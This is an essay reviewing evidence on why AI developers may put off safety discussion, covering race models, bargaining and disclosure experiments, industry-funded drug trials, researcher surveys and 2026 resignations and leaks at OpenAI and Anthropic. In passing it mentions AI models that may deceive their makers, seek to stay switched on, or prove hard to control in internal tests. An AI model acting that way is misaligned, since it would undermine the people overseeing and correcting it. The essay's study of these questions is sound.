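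The models also exclude most of the rival explanations by assumption. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms know how the hazard depends on capability, which rules out ignorance as a cause. Apart from Tan's overconfident labs, players also generally agree about the risk, which leaves little room for sincere disagreement between researchers such as LeCun and Bengio. These models can show that incentives are sufficient to produce a race, but not how much of the real delay comes from other causes.

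Players in the models choose only speeds and levels of safety, so any conclusion about the timing of safety discussion is an inference. When the faster lab gets the full prize, going fast is the better choice for any *p* below 0.5. A lab confident that *p* is below 0.5 has no commercial reason to find out whether it is 0.1 or 0.4, because the answer wouldn't change what the lab does. Safety discussion would take time and earn such a lab nothing, so the lab would have reason to put it off, even if its individual researchers were eager to start.

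## Experiments on competition and on judgement by people with a stake

Players in the race models know the odds and work out their best move. Real people may do neither, so researchers have put them in similar situations to see what they choose. Experiments can also assign stakes at random, which avoids the selection problem. But most participants are students and online recruits, playing for a few pounds or course marks.

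### A race between two players

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and paired them. Each person ran a company racing a rival for "technological supremacy". The instructions did not mention AI.

In every round, each player chose a Safe or an Unsafe move without seeing the other's choice. A Safe move took the player's company one step forward. An Unsafe move took it one and a half steps and earned 1.4 points more than a Safe one, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a game lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

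Only the winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the game. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. Players could see their current risk on screen.

The paper's formulas give these expected earnings, in points, for players who make the same move all game:

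| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10% there is hardly a dilemma, because two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. The other two versions resemble the stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other, except that players can mix Safe and Unsafe moves, which makes complete safety unstable. Against a rival who always plays Safe, one Unsafe move wins by half a step. In a nine-round game with a 90% maximum, that move carries a 10% risk and wins the whole prize instead of half.

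The main analysis covered 338 players and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected players to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but found practically no difference. They also expected a player's willingness to take risks, which they measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe moves, but it did not.

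The extra Unsafe play in the 10% version is weak evidence that players respond to risk at all. The researchers added that version only after seeing how people played the first two. They ran the versions at different times, and 69% of the players in the 10% version were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. The gap between versions is no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusts for nationality and other personal differences.

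### What predicted an unsafe move

After these failures, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe when their rival had just done so. In the fullest version of their analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were then about 1.8 times as high (*e* to the power 0.607, the log-odds coefficient). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

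Among players whose own last move was Safe and whose position in the race was average, the odds of choosing Unsafe were therefore about 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. If such a player had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move, the chance would be about 65% after an Unsafe one.

Some of this may not be a reaction to the rival. In the type of analysis the researchers had registered, which gives each pair its own baseline, the odds are only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057). The larger figure probably comes partly from pairs in which both players were inclined to choose Unsafe anyway.

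The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker still. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third. That result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and loses significance (*p* = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out what the player did in the first round. For players who had just played Unsafe, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction.

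The rules of the game may also explain why players who were behind took more chances. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who had all but lost could choose Unsafe at no risk and earn 1.4 points more each round. Those points were a reason to choose Unsafe even for a player who neither feared falling behind nor hoped to catch up. A lab losing a real race would still face a risk, because its own unsafe system could cause a disaster.

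The experiment is also limited because the risk was private. An Unsafe move could not hurt the rival or anyone else, so the game left out harm to others, which worries critics of AI companies most. The risk of harming others might have made players more careful, or they might have ignored it. The participants were not AI developers, and nobody's career or reputation depended on the result.

Every player had a rival, which is the biggest gap in the experiment as evidence that incentives cause unsafe behaviour. Without a comparison group of people who developed the technology alone, the experiment can't show how much competition added to unsafe behaviour. It does rule out ignorance of the risk, since the risk was on the screen. Players in the 90% version could hardly have thought the maximum risk was low, though they may have thought it worth taking. The game also didn't include any discussion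 of safety that a player could have postponed.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the game with seven AI language models as players and found no common strategy. The share of Unsafe moves ranged from 17% to 83% across the models, compared with 56% for people. They also tested another, smaller model on the rules. It recalled them almost perfectly but could work out the next state of the game only 22% of the time, so treating such models as stand-ins for companies would be unwise.

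### Two sides of the same lawsuit

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues used a lawsuit to test whether having a stake changes what people believe. A race game shows only what people do about a danger they already know. Two participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. They had 30 minutes to agree on a payment, and each lost $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they failed to agree, they had to accept the award of a judge who had read the same material.

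*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor 2006) explains that the experiment varied when participants learned which side they were on. Some knew before they read the file, while others found out only after they had read it and predicted the judge's award. Everyone could earn a dollar for a prediction within $5,000 of the actual award, so they had a reason to be accurate. Pairs who knew their sides from the start were less likely to settle.

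The idea behind this design was that people find it easier to read information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. If the same is true of AI developers, they will judge a danger better by forming a view before they own shares in the company or have a product to defend. A discussion held afterwards would be worse even if the developers were honest and had the same facts.

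Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested a remedy with 98 business students, using the same lawsuit and counting the results towards their course grades. Half of the pairs had to write down the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating.

| | Ordinary negotiation | After listing weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Average gap between the two sides' predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |
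| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |

In the ordinary negotiations, the plaintiff usually expected a larger award than the defendant did. After the students had listed the weaknesses in their own cases, the two sides were about equally likely to have the higher estimate. This apparently large improvement comes from a small study in which only ten pairs failed to settle, nine of them in the ordinary group.

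Telling people about the bias didn't work. In earlier research that Babcock and colleagues describe, participants who learned about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune. Training an AI company's staff to recognise conflicts of interest might have the same result. Requiring each team to write down how its own system could cause harm would be closer to the remedy that worked, although these students were arguing about a car accident and had only a modest stake in being right.

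*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who knew their role in advance again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses predict the data, favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call this a successful replication, because the results pointed the same way and participants' self-serving weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the link between knowing their role and settling less often. But the replication seems better read as evidence that the effect on settlement is small, or possibly absent.

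### A role without a reward

There is stronger evidence that taking a side changes people's predictions. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, used a classroom exercise in which 391 law students acted out a Supreme Court case on insider trading. In each group of three, one student argued for the government, one for the defendant, and one played a judge. Afterwards, the students predicted in an anonymous survey how the real court would rule.

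More than half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than 20% of those who had argued against it. Students who had played judges fell in between. In most classes, students had learned their role no more than 40 minutes earlier. Reminding some students to answer as "a neutral, sober observer" made no detectable difference.

These students gained nothing by predicting a win for their own side, so Spamann calls the effect "role-induced" rather than a "self-serving bias". An AI researcher who spends every day making the case for a system could likewise come to underrate its dangers, even with no financial stake in it. Campaigners and safety researchers who spend their days arguing that AI is dangerous could come to overrate the dangers in the same way.

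Spamann also cites work by Engel and Glöckner in which the bias lasted after people gave up their role. A bias could therefore outlast a job at an AI company, which weakens the test of whether people keep their views after leaving.

Babcock and colleagues point to evidence that experienced trial lawyers and people who negotiate teachers' contracts also show self-serving bias, although students might be easier to sway than professionals. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which found such a bias in the negotiators' ideas of fairness. As Autor notes, that study was not an experiment, and the negotiators may have been speaking strategically rather than saying what they believed.

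Experience helps only if people find out that they were wrong and accept that the fault was theirs. Babcock and colleagues think litigants would have to lose in court many times before they blamed their own judgement instead of an unfair judge. Developers get even less correction about the chance of an AI catastrophe, because years without one are compatible with a wide range of estimates. But developers could die if they are wrong, which gives them a reason to be accurate that litigants lack. None of these studies measured how much that would offset a bias.

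The lawsuit studies establish fairly well that people with identical information can reach different honest opinions because they are on different sides. Participants were rewarded for accuracy, which makes deliberate lying unlikely. Incentives and sincere judgement therefore need not be competing explanations.

### Admitting the conflict

People with a conflict of interest are often asked to declare it, as LeCun and Yampolskiy have both done voluntarily. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that disclosure can make matters worse. In experiments of this kind, one person advises another on a numerical guess, such as the value of the coins in a jar, and earns more if the other person guesses too high. People who knew about the conflict didn't discount the advice enough to correct for it, and disclosure led the advisers to exaggerate more.

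In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain and colleagues examined two reasons for this. One is strategic exaggeration. An adviser who expects listeners to cut an estimate by a fifth can cancel the cut by first raising the estimate by a quarter. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers feel less obliged to hold back because they have warned the listener.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, describe experiments by Sunita Sah and colleagues in which people felt more compelled to follow advice after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, because refusing might look like an accusation of dishonesty. The pressure eased when they could refuse in private. A colleague or official meeting an AI executive in person might feel this pressure, but someone reading an interview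 with the executive would hardly feel it.

Cain and Banker discuss two experiments in which disclosure reduced bias. It did so in Koch and Schmidt's experiment when advisers could build a reputation, and in Church and Kuang's when listeners could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker argue that both experiments made cheating unrealistically easy to detect. The advisers knew the narrow range that contained the true value, and many gave figures outside it. Real advisers can usually claim that they believed their own advice.

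This objection is reasonable, though Cain was defending studies he had co-written, in an article that declares no conflict of interest. The objection has some support from another coin-jar experiment, Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, in which advisers had reputations to protect. Deck and Tracy also found that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, and they suggest that requiring disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

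If Cain and Banker are right, disclosure should work better for statements about AI that can soon be proved wrong than for those that can't. If a company claims that its sandbox is secure, a breach can prove it wrong within months, and its reputation will suffer. But nobody can show that an executive's estimate of the chance of human extinction, say 2% rather than 10%, was mistaken, let alone dishonest. Readers who know about the executive's shares still won't know how much to adjust the number, or whether the executive has already allowed for that adjustment.

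The coin-jar experiments are weaker evidence than the lawsuit studies of what people with a stake believe. They measure advisers' advice, which may differ from the advisers' private estimates. The experiments are good evidence that incentives distort what people tell others, but they don't show whether the AI executive with the low estimate is biased or lying.

### Who pays for the drug trial

Medicine offers the best-measured case of working scientists reaching conclusions that suit their funders. In *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and device studies funded by the manufacturer with studies funded in other ways. The review was for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles and assesses medical research. The manufacturers' studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach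 a favourable conclusion. If half of the other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about two-thirds of the manufacturers' studies would.

This evidence is observational, because nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random. Companies may fund drugs that are more likely to work, which would be innocent. They may also skew the evidence by comparing a new drug with a weak alternative or leaving disappointing results unpublished. Any of these could produce the pattern even if no scientist misjudged the data.

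The usual signs of a badly run trial don't explain the difference. Lundh and colleagues found no general weakness in the methods of industry-funded studies, which did better than other studies on blinding (hiding who receives which treatment). But the conclusions of industry-funded studies matched their results less often than those of other studies did. This mismatch suggests that funding also affects how people interpret or present results, since a company's skill in choosing promising drugs can't easily explain it.

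Ignorance is a poor explanation for this, since these researchers had a product to test and data to examine. The review can't distinguish sincere bias from deliberate spin, or show how much either contributes compared with the choice of what to study.

A frontier lab that tests its own models is in much the same position as a drug company running its own trial. The 34% figure does not apply to AI, because the tests, rules and rewards differ. Lundh and colleagues could measure the effect only because medicine has many studies with other funders. A similar estimate for AI would need outside groups to run comparable tests on the same models, with the same access as the company's own staff.

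Funding from people worried about AI deserves the same scrutiny as other funding. Han's funding for the race experiment came from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. He and Fernández Domingos registered their predictions before collecting the data, so readers can see that the predictions failed and that the finding in the paper's title came from a later search of the data.

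## What AI researchers say in surveys, resignations and leaks

Unlike the experiments, surveys reach the people who build AI, although they record only what those people are willing to say.

In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 68% wanted safety research to have a higher priority than it did, and 59% wanted institutions to practise pre-publication review, which means considering what harm a paper might do before releasing it. Such a review can hold back a paper, so it counts as safety deliberation, and most of these researchers therefore supported safety deliberation three years before ChatGPT came out.

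*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a larger survey, which the research organisation AI Impacts ran in October 2023 among people who had recently published at one of six leading venues. According to TIME's profile of the organisation's co-founder, *Katja Grace*, the roughly 2,700 respondents disagreed widely about the future but agreed that safety research needed a higher priority. Half of them put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human control, at 5% or more.

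Some experts distrust that figure. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take part, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the existential-risk point of view for granted. Only about one in seven of those invited took part. If many other sceptics also stayed away, the survey overstates how worried the field is.

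In the summer of 2024, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers to name, in their own words, the one thing about AI that worried them most (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). About 11% named malicious use and 10% named misuse, while only 3% named a threat to human existence. These answers are consistent with the AI Impacts result, since a person can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud next year. But they suggest that most researchers associate "safety" with more ordinary problems than Hinton or Bengio do.

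O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of the same researchers thought AI's benefits at least matched its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a separate survey. Tech Brew (2025) reported that about 40% of the researchers thought AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% thought it should. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 responses, or about 4%, so these percentages are rough guides to the field at best.

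### Company and university researchers compared

If incentives shape opinion, researchers at companies should take the danger less seriously than equally informed researchers at universities. Several surveys allow this comparison, and most of the differences are small.

The widest gap concerns trust in companies. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,013 American experts for the Pew Research Center in 2024. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Among those at private companies, 39% said the same, even though they were in effect judging their own employers. A conflict of interest should have the most influence on a question like this, but the company experts may also have known more about their employers' precautions. University researchers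 aren't neutral either, because they compete with companies for staff and standing.

O'Donovan and colleagues found that industry researchers were more likely than academics to think the public worries too much about AI. On other questions, the two groups gave similar answers. For example, 43% of industry researchers and 47% of academics thought AI companies should need creators' explicit permission to train models on their writing and pictures, a difference that was not statistically significant. Companies save a great deal of money if they can use this material without asking, so if researchers simply adopted opinions that suited their employers, the two groups should have differed more on this question.

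Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 experts to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. Industry respondents were slightly more inclined than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, and slightly less inclined to say safety work wastes time.

| Source | Question | Industry | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | Little or no confidence in US companies on responsible AI | 39% | 60% |
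| O’Donovan and colleagues | Companies should need explicit permission to train on people's work | 43% | 47% |
| Field | Catastrophic risks are overstated (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.27 |
| Field | Safety work often slows progress and wastes time (1 to 5) | 1.86 | 2.29 |
| Field | Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.95 |

Field's industry group had 18 people judging by its share of the sample, or 14 judging by its average scores. With so few people and such varied answers, gaps of this size could easily be due to chance. The safety researchers differed much more from the other groups, averaging 1.57 on whether the risks are overstated. But most of them came from one AI safety fellowship, and people who already worry about AI are the most likely to apply for one.

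Zhang and colleagues found almost no gap between industry and academia on whether safety research deserves more priority, the question most relevant to the incentive explanation. Their data come from 2019, when much less money depended on the answer.

Bias and self-selection should both make company researchers sound less worried than other researchers, so if the gap between the two groups is small, either both effects are modest or something offsets them, such as company researchers' closer view of what the newest systems can do.

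A comparison with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction, gives a similar result. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 about the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. Experts were less worried, as the incentive explanation would predict, but only slightly, and an AI expert need not have any stake in an AI company.

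### Inside the frontier labs

These surveys group frontier-lab staff with everyone else in industry. No large survey appears to have asked frontier-lab staff and academics the same questions about how much priority safety should have. The best substitute is a set of interviews.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) spoke to 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, and nine were academics. They discussed AI that does AI research, which might improve its successors faster than people can keep track of. Twenty of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

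The participants at frontier labs all said that they and their colleagues discussed the subject regularly, and described their leaders as encouraging it. Among academics, however, one doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers even think about the problem, and another said that anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A lab researcher had the impression that academics kept quiet for fear of losing funding.

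The people with the most to gain from the technology were discussing its dangers before it existed, while people with less to gain were not. This is nearly the opposite of what the simplest incentive explanation predicts. The academics' silence fits a reputational incentive, since speaking up could damage their standing, but it also fits sincere judgement, because many academics doubted that such rapid progress was possible.

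However, discussion at work is not necessarily deliberation about safety, and the interviews contain little evidence on whether it could have changed any of the labs' decisions. Some sceptical participants also pointed out that frontier labs answer to investors and so have reason to exaggerate what their systems will do. Talk of self-improving machines may attract investors even if it worries regulators.

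The sample was not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and 25 agreed, ten of whom came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. Researchers who enjoy discussing the subject were probably more likely to accept.

Anthropic has surveyed its own staff on a much larger scale. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports a sample of 1,334 staff and 10,980 US adults, who answered mostly the same questions in August 2026.

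The questions were about capabilities, jobs and the economy, so the answers don't show how much priority the staff give to safety. In Field's survey, 42% of experts agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about. Staff who expect Nobel-level discoveries within four years can't easily use that excuse for delay.

Sacher and colleagues also found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work tended to expect higher unemployment. The link was about equally strong among Anthropic's staff and the public, so the staff had evidently not persuaded themselves that their product would be harmless to workers. But high expectations of AI benefit a company that sells it, and nobody can tell from a survey how much that influences the people who hold them.

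### Why support for safety doesn't bring it forward

Most researchers have said since at least 2019 that they want more safety work. If developers still discuss safety late, indifference can't be the whole reason.

One possible answer is that researchers face a collective action problem. A researcher may want the whole field to be more careful but see little point in being the only one. In Gan's model, even a whole lab achieved fairly little by slowing down alone, and one employee is a small part of a lab.

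If this is the reason, researchers should support rules that bind everyone, and to some extent they do. McClain and colleagues found that 56% of experts worried more about the US government regulating AI too little than too much. The majority support for pre-publication review in 2019 is further evidence.

Experts also see competition as a danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how a panel of 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts gave competitive dynamics, a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, the same as AI with dangerous capabilities. They put the chance of competition leading to a catastrophe within five years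 at 16.6% if companies and governments carried on as they were.

With practical precautions in place, the panel still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, but competition was no longer among them. The experts therefore seem to think the race is dangerous but can be moderated. Their broad definition of catastrophe included a financial loss of more than $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths, so the 16.6% figure is not an estimate of the chance of anything like extinction.

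Saeri and colleagues report that their panel assigned most responsibility for addressing the risks to AI developers and to governments and other rule-makers, but judged users and the public to be the most vulnerable. This mismatch resembles the conflict of interest in this debate, because the groups best placed to prevent the harm would not bear most of it.

Researchers agree more readily that there is a problem than on a rule to address it. Field and colleagues' participants were divided over red lines, which are limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if a system crossed them. One participant argued that a precise limit, such as a test score, becomes a poor measure of the danger it is meant to track. A frontier-lab researcher thought that checking compliance would be "a nightmare". Almost all participants favoured more transparency, which is less demanding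 for a lab than stopping development.

Collective action explains well why researchers keep building AI, but less well why they would put off discussing safety, because a lab can have that discussion without losing its place in the race. To explain the delay, one must also assume that the discussion might reach an unwelcome conclusion, or that the person who starts it would suffer for it, as the academics feared.

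The other possible answer is that researchers care less about safety than they say. Respondents can agree that safety research deserves more priority without giving anything up or saying what should have less. A better question would be how many months of progress, or what share of a computing budget, they would give up for safety.

Field's results allow a rough test of this. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 63% had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek the same useful things, such as staying switched on. If the same people answered both questions, at least 40% thought researchers should be concerned but did not know one of the central arguments for concern.

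That doesn't prove insincerity, because someone can work hard to make a system reliable without knowing this vocabulary, and people often endorse a duty that they expect specialists to carry out. Field found that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas, and concluded that the field needs clearer explanations. But the lack of concern could just as easily be the cause, since unconcerned people may see no reason to read about the subject.

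Zhang and colleagues asked researchers what they would do if their employer decided to work on weapons. This comes closer to measuring commitment, but resignations are better evidence because they are actions rather than answers about a hypothetical case.

Some of the delay may also come from an honest view of where the danger lies, rather than from self-interest. Nearly a quarter of the answers that O'Donovan and colleagues collected concerned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. A researcher who thinks the danger comes from users will naturally think about it near release, whereas one who fears that the model itself may deceive its makers has reason to start before training. Two-thirds of the respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects, so most were not simply passing the blame to users.

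### Paying for silence

Before 2024, the public heard little criticism from former OpenAI employees. In May of that year, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that one reason was that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's shares. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

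Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, had refused to sign when he left that spring. He believed this would cost his family about 85% of its wealth. He didn't lose the money, because OpenAI changed its policy, but he could not have known that would happen when he refused.

OpenAI had tied a financial incentive directly to what former employees said. The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out, so their earlier silence is almost worthless as evidence that they were content. The threat is weaker evidence about when OpenAI discussed safety internally, because the promise covered criticism of any kind and applied to people who no longer took part in the company's decisions.

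Jan Leike, who had jointly led the OpenAI team looking for ways to control AI far more capable than people, left in the same month. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI had started thinking about superintelligence early, creating the team before any such system existed. If Leike was right, the trouble was that the team lost out to products in the competition for resources. Discussing safety early can be as ineffective as discussing it late if nobody funds the work the discussion recommends.

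Leike soon joined Anthropic, another frontier lab. His departure is therefore good evidence of what he thought about OpenAI, but it provides little evidence of whether people who fear the technology are willing to give up their stake in it.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and that confidentiality agreements stop the people who know most from speaking. They asked companies not to punish or forbid criticism of risks, and to set up an anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, which illustrates their complaint but also prevents outsiders from judging what they knew.

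### The resignations of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and that he accused both of "gambling with our lives".

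Coxon argued that the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. He described a collective action problem he had been part of, in which researchers could see the hazards clearly but carried on because they believed a competitor would go faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), replied publicly the next day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and he estimated the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

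Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger, but Hubinger defended Anthropic's efforts, while Coxon had said that neither lab was acting responsibly. Stanciuc describes the situation as a trap rather than hypocrisy, saying that everyone believes in the risk but nobody thinks stopping alone would help.

Hubinger's reply is valuable evidence because he still worked at Anthropic when he gave it, so critics can't dismiss him as a bitter former employee. It also doesn't help a company commercially when its own specialist says it lacks a plan for its central problem. However, Anthropic has a reputation for candour to maintain, so the statement may have hurt him less there than it would have elsewhere.

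David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October. Digital Market Reports wrote that he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. Both statements can be true, because a company may sometimes slow down and still have a culture that discourages it.

Researchers who resign give up a stake in their company and keep their knowledge, but their cases don't separate incentives from other causes of alarm, because the alarm comes before the resignation. Coxon presumably became alarmed while Anthropic was still paying him, and then left because of it. His case shows that a salary does not prevent alarm, but it can't show that losing a salary frees people to feel it.

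People who speak out when they leave a lab are also self-selected. Someone who leaves satisfied, or for a better offer, has no reason to announce that all is well. A few striking resignations could therefore come from a workforce that is mostly worried or mostly calm.

How much weight a leaver's words deserve depends partly on what they gave up. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign was a costly signal. Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether, which means forgoing its future pay, while Leike stayed in it. Resigning can also bring rewards, such as public attention and respect from people who share the leaver's fears, but few of these are likely to match the pay at a frontier lab.

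Coxon and Hubinger probably had similar information and similar views of the danger, yet Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. Incentives may have affected that choice even if they didn't affect either man's beliefs, as with the start-up employee who mentioned his house and car. But Hubinger may equally have concluded that he could do more good inside, and an outside observer can't tell from his behaviour which explanation is right.

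### What employees told Axios

In November 2026, the news site Axios published *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen people who knew about the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the most powerful models they had built. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

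Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Researchers and employees with direct knowledge of the issue feared that executives would choose profit over safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

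This was a discussion about safety, because it concerned whether to release models and even whether to train them. It came late for the models in question, which already existed and were in use inside the companies, but early for the next generation. Employees who want to halt training are raising the matter before there is anything to test.

The report supports more than one explanation of the delay. According to Mills's sources, recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers, and the companies were finding the models difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. This fits the ignorance explanation, since a working system gave people something definite to discuss. The employees' distrust of their executives fits the incentive explanation, but they feared what executives would do, and the report gives no example of executives releasing a model after their own safety staff had objected.

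Anonymous sources are hard to judge. They may speak more frankly than a named employee with shares in the company, but they also lose nothing if they exaggerate. The reporter chooses whom to quote, and worried people are more likely to contact a reporter. With more than two dozen sources, the account at least doesn't rest on a single disgruntled employee, and neither company denied in its reply that the debate was taking place.

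Some insiders favoured keeping the most capable models within the companies, but Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face breach supports that objection, because unreleased models were responsible for it. A decision not to release a model can also look cautious while helping a lab compete. In twelve of the interviews by Field and colleagues, participants suggested that labs would keep models that speed up AI research to themselves to preserve an advantage over rivals.

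### Whether to leave or stay

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. People who agree about almost everything else, such as Coxon and Hubinger, disagree about this advice.

One argument for leaving is that frontier labs depend on a small number of highly skilled people, so a departure can slow a lab down, at least until it finds a replacement. Another is that the presence of respected safety researchers reassures regulators, customers and new recruits, whether or not anyone acts on their advice. Researchers who spend years inside a lab may also come to see its choices as reasonable without noticing that their views have changed, much as Spamann's law students soon favoured the side they had been given.

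Researchers who stay can answer that someone less careful would take their place. They also have access to unreleased models, which outsiders can't study without the company's permission. They may be able to persuade leaders who, according to interview participants, were already raising the subject. The public would also know less if they all left. Hubinger's admission mattered because he was still at Anthropic, and Mills could not have written about the internal debates without people who knew what was said in them.

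The strength of Hinton's "normal excuse", that somebody else would do the work, depends on the job. Losing a pretraining researcher such as Coxon slows the lab somewhat, while losing a safety researcher may make it less cautious. A call to resign that appeals mainly to people who prioritise safety is likely to remove more safety researchers than pretraining researchers, which would leave decisions to the colleagues who worry least.

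But safety researchers may also allow a company to go faster. If a lab won't release a model until its own specialists are satisfied, their work allows an earlier release, and the lab would have to wait if they left. If the lab would release the model anyway, their departure leaves fewer people likely to object. The choice to stay or leave therefore depends on whether executives would hold back a valuable model on the advice of their own staff, which the employees who spoke to Axios doubted.

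A hundred resignations on the same day could halt a project at a large company, while a single one would do little harm. Each worried employee might be willing to leave if the others did, but otherwise prefer to stay and exert some influence. This is the stag hunt again, with employees in place of labs. A public appeal from someone as well known as Bengio could help them act together, even though he would give up nothing by making it. It would have to reach people who build capabilities as well as those who study safety, and convince enough of them that their colleagues were about to leave too.

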